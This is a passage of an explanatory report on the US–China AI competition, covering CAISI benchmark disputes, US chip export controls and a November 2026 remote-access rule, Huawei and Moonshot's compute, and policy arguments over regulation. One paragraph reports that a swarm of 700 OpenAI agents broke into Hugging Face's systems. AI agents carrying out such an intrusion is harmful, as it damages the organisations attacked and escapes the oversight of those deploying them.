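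The two charts may disagree less than they seem to, because a gap that is steady on one scale can be widening on the other. Artificial Analysis scores run from 0 to 100, whereas CAISI's scale is based on odds and has no upper limit. If an American model scores 60% and a Chinese one 50%, and their successors score 90% and 80%, the difference is ten points both times, but the ratio of the odds rises from 1.5 to 2.25.

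CAISI's main defence is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which V4 did well. The near-ties in mathematics support this, since CAISI reported them and counted them towards the overall score. This defence is weaker for one of the report's charts, which shows DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks beside only those CAISI tests on which V4 fell behind. CAISI also ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a technical mistake that lowered V4's scores less likely.

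CAISI has also published some findings that were unwelcome to the administration, which it would be unlikely to do if it only wanted to make China look weak. In 2025, it reported that an American model was 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance, but in 2026 it found V4 cheaper than its American rival on most tests. It then reported a shorter lag for GLM-5.2.

Even with a commitment to fixed tests, some reports may not be published. In August 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick about press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing some of its assessments. He also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese censorship and propaganda, although it was supposed to study them under the administration's own AI Action Plan. In its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking,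 CAISI found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The reports on V4 and GLM-5.2 contain no comparable results.

Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, but anyone can compare the reports and see that the censorship results are missing. He also described instability at the top of the agency, where one director lost his job after four days in April and his successor left after three months.

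The Decoder suspects CAISI of making Chinese models look weaker than they are, while Khanna accuses it of withholding findings that would make those models look bad. Neither has shown that CAISI altered a capability score. Selective publication could still distort the overall picture, because nobody outside the government knows what the missing assessments found. Epoch AI's independent estimate of an average lag of seven months is close to CAISI's figures of six and eight months, which is a good reason to take CAISI's figures seriously.

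## US restrictions, from surveillance companies to rented computing

On 7 October 2019, the US Commerce Department announced it was adding 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List because of the repression of Muslims in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bureaus and other public bodies in the region, and eight were companies, including Hikvision, Dahua, iFlytek, SenseTime and Megvii. Seven years later, the most important US restrictions apply to computing power and cover any company headquartered in China, whether or not it has worked for the police.

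### What a listing does

Anyone sending US technology to a listed organisation needs a licence. The requirement covers almost everything made in the United States, from chips to software, and goods made elsewhere if controlled American parts account for more than a quarter of their value. The department said it would refuse licences for most items by default. A listing doesn't stop an organisation from selling to Americans or receiving American investment.

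The government may list any organisation that acts against US national security or foreign policy interests. The department argued that the 28 organisations had taken part in the mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims, and that these abuses were contrary to US foreign policy. It didn't publish evidence for each company, but Human Rights Watch had already documented iFlytek's sales to police in Xinjiang.

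Other laws covered purchases and investment. A 2018 act of Congress barred federal agencies from buying Hikvision and Dahua equipment starting in August 2019, and from hiring contractors that used it starting in August 2020. In November 2022, the US communications regulator stopped approving new models from the two companies for security uses. In early 2024, Dahua agreed to sell its American subsidiary to a Taiwanese company for about $15 million.

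The Treasury barred Americans from buying SenseTime's shares on 10 December 2021, just before the company was due to float in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and raised about $740 million later that month. The Treasury extended the ban to Megvii, CloudWalk and the face recognition company Yitu on 16 December.

None of this stopped the companies from growing. The table gives revenue in billions of yuan, from their annual accounts.

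| Company | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 | Change, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | 57.7 | 81.4 | 92.5 | +60% |
| Dahua | 26.1 | 32.8 | 32.2 | +23% |
| iFlytek | 10.1 | 18.3 | 23.3 | +132% |
| SenseTime | 3.0 | 4.7 | 3.8 | +25% |

The listed companies might have grown faster without the restrictions. But SenseTime's revenue fell after 2021 mainly because Chinese city governments roughly halved their purchases in 2022 as their budgets shrank. The restrictions also did little visible damage to the companies' technology. SenseTime and CloudWalk, which was listed in 2020, were still among the leaders in NIST's face recognition tests in 2023. Running a face recognition system takes far less computing than training a large language model, so Chinese companies could replace many American parts.

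A listing also applies only to the organisations it names. SenseTime told investors in 2021 that its listing covered just one subsidiary in Beijing. In September 2025, the Commerce Department tried to close this gap with an "affiliates rule", which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Transport Topics' *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms* explains that the rule was meant to stop companies such as Huawei from getting restricted technology through subsidiaries.

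The administration suspended it within weeks, after Presidents Trump and Xi met to ease trade tensions. Transport Topics reports that officials expected a one-year delay to reduce licence applications by 245. The suspension was to run until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025), the official journal of US regulations. PRIA's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech*, an automated summary of federal rules, gives the new end date as 10 January 2027.

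### From named companies to a whole country

In October 2022, the Commerce Department began to control chips by their performance. Its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, released rules on 7 October for advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them, as the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. The bureau aimed the rules at China's military modernisation and at surveillance, so human rights remained part of the justification, as in 2019. But the new rules covered every buyer in China, including universities and start-ups that made chatbots.

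A regulator who controls chips by performance needs a measure that works across designs. The bureau multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Chips usually work about twice as fast when the numbers have half as many bits, so the product stays roughly the same. The bureau now calls it total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's H100 manages about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

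1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- TPP of at least 4,800;
- connections to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training language models, had a score of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded to the restrictions with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but reduced the connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second. Both were legal to sell in China, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

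The October 2023 revision dropped the connection-speed test. A chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and it had at least 5.92 points per square millimetre of silicon. The density test prevented manufacturers from selling small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, exporters had to notify the government about some chips just below the limit, and chips for consumer products had an exemption. The revision also required a licence for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world.

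### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia again designed a chip to fit the rules, the H20. The notification requirement began at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for slower chips. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370, just over 1% below the threshold, and a density of 2.9.

The H20 is poor for training but good for running a finished model. To write each token for a single user, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, and memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic does. With 30 billion active parameters at one byte each, the upper limits are

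H20: 4,000 gigabytes per second / 30 gigabytes ≈ 133 tokens per second

H100: 3,350 / 30 ≈ 112 tokens per second

The permitted chip outperforms the banned H100 on this task, despite having only about 15% of its TPP. The thresholds covered arithmetic performance but not memory.

US policy on the H20 changed twice in 2025. In April, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip to China, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July, the administration promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. By then, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, partly over alleged security flaws that Nvidia denied. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the following quarter.

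In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change effective in January. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, chips with a TPP below 21,000 moved from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. That limit was more than four times the 4,800 set in 2022. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible, argued that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

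| Nvidia chip | TPP | 2022 rule for China | 2023 rule for China | January 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence | Licence | Case by case |
| H800 | 15,800 | No licence | Licence | Case by case |
| H20 | 2,370 | No licence | No licence | Licence (since April 2025) |
| H200 | 15,800 | Licence | Licence | Case by case |
| B200 | 36,000 | Licence | Licence | Presumed refusal |

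Exporters of the H200 have to show that American customers still have enough chips, that the buyer has adequate security and that an independent laboratory has tested the goods. They also have to list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. US permission doesn't guarantee sales. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs had first blocked the H200 and that Beijing then approved an initial batch.

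### Why renting was legal

A Chinese laboratory could also rent time on American chips in a foreign data centre instead of importing them. In 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, because no goods or software changed hands. It repeated this view in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that before November 2026 the controls did not bar data centres from offering customers remote access to chips that their countries couldn't receive.

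The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that exporters had needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this had been in some doubt since the administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licensing. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore couldn't buy the chips unless the exporter had a licence, but it could rent them from a Singaporean company.

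### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this opening. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Like other recent US government documents, it uses "super intelligence" as the official name for AI.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement by not asking. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

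Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of more than 12 million. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

or about 330 of the newer B200s. The limit applies to a single data centre, or to several that operate as one. It also applies if a centre starts serving Chinese customers after it has received its chips. In that case, the owner or operator needs the licence.

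The threshold leaves room for experiments and for training a strong model of 2024, but not for competing at the frontier. The official training run of DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million H800 hours. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so 760 of either chip could repeat that run in about five months. The same number would need about 2.4 years to train Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, assuming Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens and got as much work out of each chip as DeepSeek did.

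A company could rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres. That would help it serve customers, since each centre can run its own copy of a model. It would be much less useful for a large training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

One of the rule's two main exceptions is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, which don't count towards the new data centre requirement. This matters to companies like ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which also develops language models. Much of the same hardware can be used for both recommender systems and language models, so data centre operators may struggle to prove which one a customer is working on.

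The other exception covers five countries that the government considers likely smuggling routes: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there, even if no Chinese customer is involved, but companies headquartered in America are exempt if the exporter files the required reports. The bureau says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

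### When the rule applies

Press accounts of the rule differ on where and when it applies. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes restrictions on data centres in countries under arms embargoes. But the rule's text covers data centres "wherever located" and applies based on where the customer is headquartered. A data centre in Indonesia or France is therefore covered if it serves a Chinese company above the threshold.

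The rule took effect on publication, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's website dates to 19 November. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story from 16 November, wrongly says that it took effect immediately.

The rule's 90-day grace period applies to data centres that were already supplying significant computing to Chinese companies before 19 November. They must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Johnson writes that the 90 days apply to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but new shipments have no grace period except a conditional 30 days for goods already on their way.

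It is unclear what happens to an existing provider that misses the deadline. Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau makes contestable claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements with Chinese customers. A data centre may challenge a penalty if it bought its chips lawfully when renting them out was also lawful. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the bureau could still change the text.

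The position on 5 December 2026 was therefore as follows:

| Activity | Position |
|---|---|
| Exports to companies on the Entity List | Licence needed |
| Exports to their majority-owned affiliates | Extra restrictions suspended, reportedly until 10 January 2027 |
| H200-class chips to China | Licence needed, decided case by case |
| Faster chips, such as the B200, to China | Licence needed, with presumed refusal |
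| Advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Licence needed since November 2023 |
| New chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies above the threshold | Licence needed since 19 November 2026, decided case by case |
| Existing services to Chinese companies above the threshold | Provider must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Formally repealed |

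The administration was divided over the timing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late in restricting chip sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for smuggling. Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

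In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as an important step. Some members of Congress want a more lasting solution. The House has passed a bill by the Republican Mike Lawler to extend export controls to remote access itself. The November rule works by controlling the shipment and use of chips, and a later administration could withdraw it as easily as this one withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

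### How much computing China has

Epoch AI's shares of AI compute, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, imply a ratio of roughly seven to one. Adding smuggled chips, at its median estimate of a third of China's total, to its lower figure of just over 5% gives

5% / (1 − 1/3) ≈ 7.5%

The two estimates are therefore fairly close, given how uncertain the smuggling figure is. Neither includes the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or Indonesia, so both understate what Chinese laboratories could use before November 2026.

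The controls can't explain the whole gap. American technology companies have spent far more on data centres than Chinese companies have, and would presumably have bought more chips even without the controls. But Chinese companies have tried hard to get chips they couldn't buy legally, which suggests that the controls do hold them back.

Smuggling is the clearest sign of this. On the day in December 2025 that Trump announced he would allow H200 sales, the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The Megaspeed case may be much larger. Johnson cites reports that a Chinese businesswoman, Alice Huang, helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties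 to her.

According to ABC News, Megaspeed also rented computing to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, which was legal at the time. The $12 billion is therefore not an estimate of smuggling. US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Singapore has investigated whether the company made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia.

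### Huawei's chips

The United States put Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, on the Entity List in May 2019, and in 2020 cut it off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its best chips. Huawei then turned to SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer without access to the most advanced chipmaking machines.

Its Ascend 910C, the main model of 2025, has about 80% of the H100's TPP. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. If all were 910Cs, they would equal

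200,000 × 0.8 = 160,000 H100s

A month later, Elon Musk said that his company xAI was training Grok with 230,000 Nvidia chips in one data centre. Kessler runs the controls and has an interest in showing that they work. Other estimates of Huawei's output were several times higher. Some of that output depended on foreign parts. In March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million Ascend processor dies for Huawei through intermediaries, and each 910C uses two of them.

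The November rule also leaves chip designers from restricted countries with fewer ways to deceive a foreign factory into believing that their designs fall below the export limits.

Huawei's published plans show that its individual chips are years behind Nvidia's. In September 2025, it announced that the Ascend 960, due in late 2027, would perform two quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, almost exactly the speed Nvidia's H100 reached in 2022. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting thousands of them, which takes more electricity and more skilled engineering. China has plenty of both, but it also needs to produce the chips in very large numbers.

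Chris McGuire, a former White House official at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's annual production would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027. He expected Huawei to improve, but Nvidia to improve faster. McGuire supports strict controls, and his 2027 figure is a forecast.

### Moonshot's dependence on rented chips

Moonshot, a leading laboratory, stopped taking new subscribers on 20 July 2026, four days after it announced Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, attributes this to surging demand and a lack of compute. American companies have also limited access to popular models, so a shortage after a successful launch is by itself weak evidence about the effect of export controls.

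*GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites The Information, a technology news site, for the claim that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to the development of Moonshot's K3. In late July, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that K4 would be significantly larger than K3 and that Moonshot wanted more of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, which include the B200. By early November, the company was looking for chips in Europe, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). Neoclouds specialise in renting out AI chips.

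These arrangements were legal, but *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes allegations that Moonshot used export-controlled Nvidia hardware while developing K3. In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg report on a contract for 32 servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip that is banned in China. Moonshot disputes the documents.

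Even if they are genuine, the deal was small. Assuming the usual eight chips per server, it covered 256 chips, which can do about as much 8-bit arithmetic as 600 H800s. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3.

The new rule had an immediate effect. In the week the government announced it, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, which cites two people. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that money would have paid for

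$150 million / ($3 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 5,700 chips for a year

This is about 17 times the threshold for B200s. On the same assumptions as before, that many chips could train a model of K3's size in under two months.

According to insiders cited by Cornelißen, the time between Moonshot's top models could grow from six months to twelve or more if the company loses all access to foreign computing. K4 would then arrive in mid-2027. The loss may not be complete, because the bureau may still grant licences and small rentals remain legal.

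A year between major models would also be less of a change than it seems, since Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026. The six-month interval holds only if one counts K2.5, an improved version of K2 released in January 2026. If K4 comes out in July 2027, Moonshot will have kept its pace between generations, but American companies may have released several stronger models by then. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 faces a similar risk.

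### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Critics argue that the controls defeat their own purpose, because keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected market and forces Chinese laboratories to find cheaper methods. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He was not a neutral judge, since the controls had cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales, but a Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's H100 chips clearly has more reason to buy Huawei's Ascend chips.

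There is some evidence for this. iFlytek, which lost access to Nvidia's best chips because of its 2019 listing, says it trains its language models on Huawei chips. Z.ai has begun using a data centre with Chinese chips. Early customers like these help a chipmaker find faults and improve its software. Nvidia's software is one of its main advantages.

But China was already trying to replace foreign chips. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and its 2017 AI plan listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses. In 2025 Beijing discouraged H20 purchases, which suggests that it would protect Huawei's market even if Washington allowed every sale.

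The critics' argument also depends on which controls they mean. A ban on Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's, but limits on chipmaking machines and advanced memory restrict how many Huawei can supply. If those limits hold, Huawei may be unable to make enough chips to replace the missing American ones, however many orders it gets. Several senators want to press the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the chipmaking equipment, to match US restrictions.

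The case that the restrictions led to more efficient methods is stronger, because DeepSeek had to design V3's training around the H800's limits. But companies with plenty of chips also want to save money, so DeepSeek might have developed some of its methods anyway. It also published them, so American laboratories can use them on far more chips. If a method doubles what everyone gets from each chip, a laboratory with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective compute.

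Chinese developers describe compute as a serious constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less compute for training. A month later, Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers used up most of its computing, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less.

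These developers' behaviour is consistent with their statements about a chip shortage, though a laboratory that is behind has an incentive to blame one. If Chinese chips were already an adequate substitute, Moonshot would have had little reason to look for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and Europe. Some of that demand may reflect the effort of rewriting software for Huawei's chips, and that effort would fall with time.

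The controls may therefore slow Chinese laboratories now but strengthen Chinese chipmakers in the 2030s. The present shortage is much better documented than the later benefit, which depends on whether SMIC and Chinese memory companies can increase production without the best foreign machines. If Moonshot trains K4 mainly on Chinese chips and releases it on time, the case that the controls are holding Chinese developers back will look considerably weaker.

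## What American policymakers infer from the gap

Americans who agree about the size of the gap can still disagree about what to do. One person may see a six-month lag as a safety margin and another as an emergency, because they make different assumptions about how burdensome regulation is and how much a lead matters. Opponents of technology regulation cited competition with China long before chatbots. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned Congress that breaking up Facebook would strengthen its Chinese competitors, and *Regulate or Compete?*, an essay on the "China factor" in US policy, finds the same worry in debates on privacy rules.

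### Far enough ahead to regulate

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that regulation might slow American industry so much that China or someone else would move ahead. A month later, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) argued in the Foreign Affairs essay *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that such fears were overblown. They wrote that Chinese language models were years behind and relied on American research and chips, and that censorship and strict rules already limited Chinese developers more than American ones. They concluded that China wasn't in a position to surge ahead even if new laws slowed American companies, and that Congress should legislate because AI was already doing harm.

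Several of the factual premises have aged badly:

| Premise in 2023 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese language models are at least two or three years behind | Wrong on Epoch AI's index, where the longest lag since 2023 is 14 months |
| Chinese progress relies on reproducing foreign research | Partly out of date, since DeepSeek and Moonshot have published methods of their own |
| Chinese laboratories need American chips (17 models used Nvidia's, three used Chinese ones) | Still largely true of the leading models, though Chan reports that Chinese chips had 41% of China's market in 2025 |
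| Censorship makes it hard to build a useful chatbot | Censorship continues, but it hasn't prevented strong models for coding and mathematics |
| Draft rules would make developers verify the truth of their training data | The final rules of July 2023 asked only for steps to improve accuracy, and exempted research not offered to the public |

The estimate of two or three years came from conversations with Chinese AI researchers. The essay also cited disappointing products such as Baidu's Ernie Bot, whose launch event showed only recorded examples. The launch was good evidence that Ernie Bot was weak, but a poor guide to how quickly other Chinese companies would improve.

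The conclusion didn't need a lag of years, though. Congress can also regulate safely if the rules cost little time, and Toner, Xiao and Ding made this point too, writing that carefully designed regulation need not obstruct innovation. Suppose a compulsory safety test delays every American release by one month. A lead of seven months falls to six and then stays there, because each later model is also one month late. A rule that slowed American progress by 10% would do more damage, since the lead would shrink by a tenth of a month every month. Even so, it would last

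7 / 0.1 = 70 months

if Chinese progress continued at its old speed. It might well slow down too. The essay compared Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, and those that train on American models' answers still get some help of this kind.

The United States could have adopted almost any AI regulation without losing a three-year lead, but whether it can keep a seven-month lead depends on the regulation. The essay's case for well-designed regulation therefore still holds, but its reassurance about the effect on the lead is weaker.

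The essay also cited the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on inflated estimates of Soviet strength. That history is a reason to check the evidence, but it doesn't mean the next estimate will be too high. American Affairs, a policy journal, used DeepSeek's R1 as an example of Americans underestimating Chinese progress and being surprised by it.

### Too close to slow down

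Three years later, the debate started from the opposite premise. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI in early June 2026, and that two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had a bipartisan draft law. The order only set up voluntary evaluations, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. But officials also held back the newest American models for several weeks because they feared hackers would use them.

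When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 that July, the investor David Sacks used it to argue against such measures. Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports his argument that Chinese models are now close, while American politicians are banning new data centres and pushing for federal agencies to approve models before release. He wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," and argued that other countries won't follow American rules if the United States bogs itself down.

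The best example for this argument is an attack on Hugging Face. According to Duncan's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*, the company tried to defend itself with American commercial models, but their safeguards against hacking got in the way, so it used a Chinese model. Badly targeted safeguards clearly hinder defenders. But the attack also seems to have come from American software. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes how a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident therefore also supports stricter control of frontier models before release.

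A more general weakness of Sacks's argument is that people draw the same conclusion whatever the size of the gap. In 2023, Altman warned about losing to China, which many experts thought was years behind. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan made "dominance" in a global race its primary goal and called for cutting red tape, as Lawfare recounts. If America must protect a large lead and must not slow down when its lead is small, K3's test scores add little to the case. K3 also came from a country with binding rules on generative AI, so regulation alone doesn't keep a company from reaching the frontier.

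The case against any delay is strongest if the race has a finish line, because even one lost month could then be decisive. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of a finish line to a belief that became popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT's release. The belief was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost every intellectual task, would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.

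*The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, replies that neither country can achieve true dominance. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but warns that a strategy of maximum speed could produce outcomes far worse than the threat. Benchmark results cannot settle this disagreement, because it concerns how future AI will develop. Chan doubts that the two countries are in the same race. He told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve many industries rather than to reach AGI, although DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI.

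A small gap may also be a reason to negotiate. If China were three years behind, the United States could slow down alone and keep its lead, so it would gain little from an agreement. A six-month lead could disappear if the United States slowed down alone, but not necessarily if both countries did. The Institute for Law & AI argued for a deal after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for a slower pace.

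Such an agreement would be harder to keep in a close race, because a country that cheated for six months could catch up or take the lead. Each side would need a way to check the other's large training runs. The reply to Sacks therefore depends on how good the available verification methods are, but it does show that China being close doesn't directly imply that the US shouldn't slow down.

### Caught up, so change the controls

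Two days after the announcement of K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who had previously advised the State Department on relations with China, published "China has caught up in frontier AI". *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes him as writing that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". He told Duncan that if Chinese models kept improving, the race would be about deploying frontier AI rather than building it. According to UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model* (2026), he thinks export controls haven't stopped Chinese development but do slow its expansion by limiting compute.

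Others still saw a gap of several months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put Kimi K3 at least four months behind, and probably six, in *On Kimi K3* (thezvi). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said six to eight months in an interview, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026). The broader tests support these estimates. But confident dismissals of China's chances had been no more accurate. About a week before K3's release, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

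Fedasiuk's policy advice depends little on whether the gap is weeks or months. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, makes four proposals:

- CAISI or another independent body should learn to verify accusations of illicit distillation, because the evidence so far comes from the accusers.
- The government should sanction laboratories that use fake accounts and deception, but not those that distil models whose owners allow it.
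- Companies should have to disclose which base model their AI services use and where they process customers' data.
- Government purchases and research funding should support American open-weight models.

These would make as much sense with a gap of six months as with one of six weeks. The essay's weakest claim is that Chinese open-source models now account for "the majority of global AI workloads". It doesn't define a workload, and counting tokens, users or revenue could give very different answers. The leading Chinese companies are far behind by revenue.

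McGuire wants much tighter restrictions. He would forbid American businesses to deal with Chinese AI companies, stop American cloud providers from hosting Chinese models, and use export controls to prevent anyone from running those models on American chips. He would not punish individuals who download a model. One of his reasons is that Chinese models might insert security flaws into American software, and users couldn't detect this by looking at the weights.

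Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* also favours restrictions, but concedes that a company can run an open-weight model entirely on American hardware, so that no data goes to China. The model may still have hidden flaws. Testing could reduce that risk, but nobody can yet prove that a model of this size, Chinese or American, is free of them.

McGuire also argues that the controls would help the United States regulate AI at home. As long as China is close, he says, American politicians will find it very hard to pass rules that narrow the gap, and Chinese companies will cut corners on safety because they believe they can catch up. He thinks cutting Chinese companies off from American technology would widen the lead and give Washington time to regulate well. He agrees with Toner, Xiao and Ding that a large lead makes regulation easier, but thinks the government has to create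 that lead first.

The plan depends on Washington using the extra time to regulate, and the history of the debate gives little reason to expect that. Politicians cited China as a reason to delay regulation even when they believed the American lead was large. A complete cut-off would also leave the United States with less to offer China in a negotiation.

Critics of containment draw the opposite lesson from K3. CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute* argues that restricting chip sales helps American companies for only a few years, because China will eventually make advanced chips itself. Chan makes a similar forecast and would keep the controls while putting most of the effort into American AI.

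Moonshot's K3 model doesn't settle the dispute over export controls. According to McGuire, the White House said that Moonshot trained it on banned American chips in Thailand. If that is true, the controls failed to keep Moonshot from using the chips, which is a reason to enforce them better but also a reason to doubt that anyone can. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens after the first few years. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) described a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them robustly, and judged a middle path more likely than either.

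A rival can cause trouble without catching up. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the policy researcher Anton Leicht considered what would happen if a Chinese developer stayed four months behind and gave its models away. American defenders would have four months to prepare before terrorists and hostile governments had the same capability, and American companies would have that long to sell an exclusive product. The lag therefore gives defenders time to fix weaknesses in computer security, and governments can make better use of that time even if they fail to lengthen it.

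### Adoption across the economy

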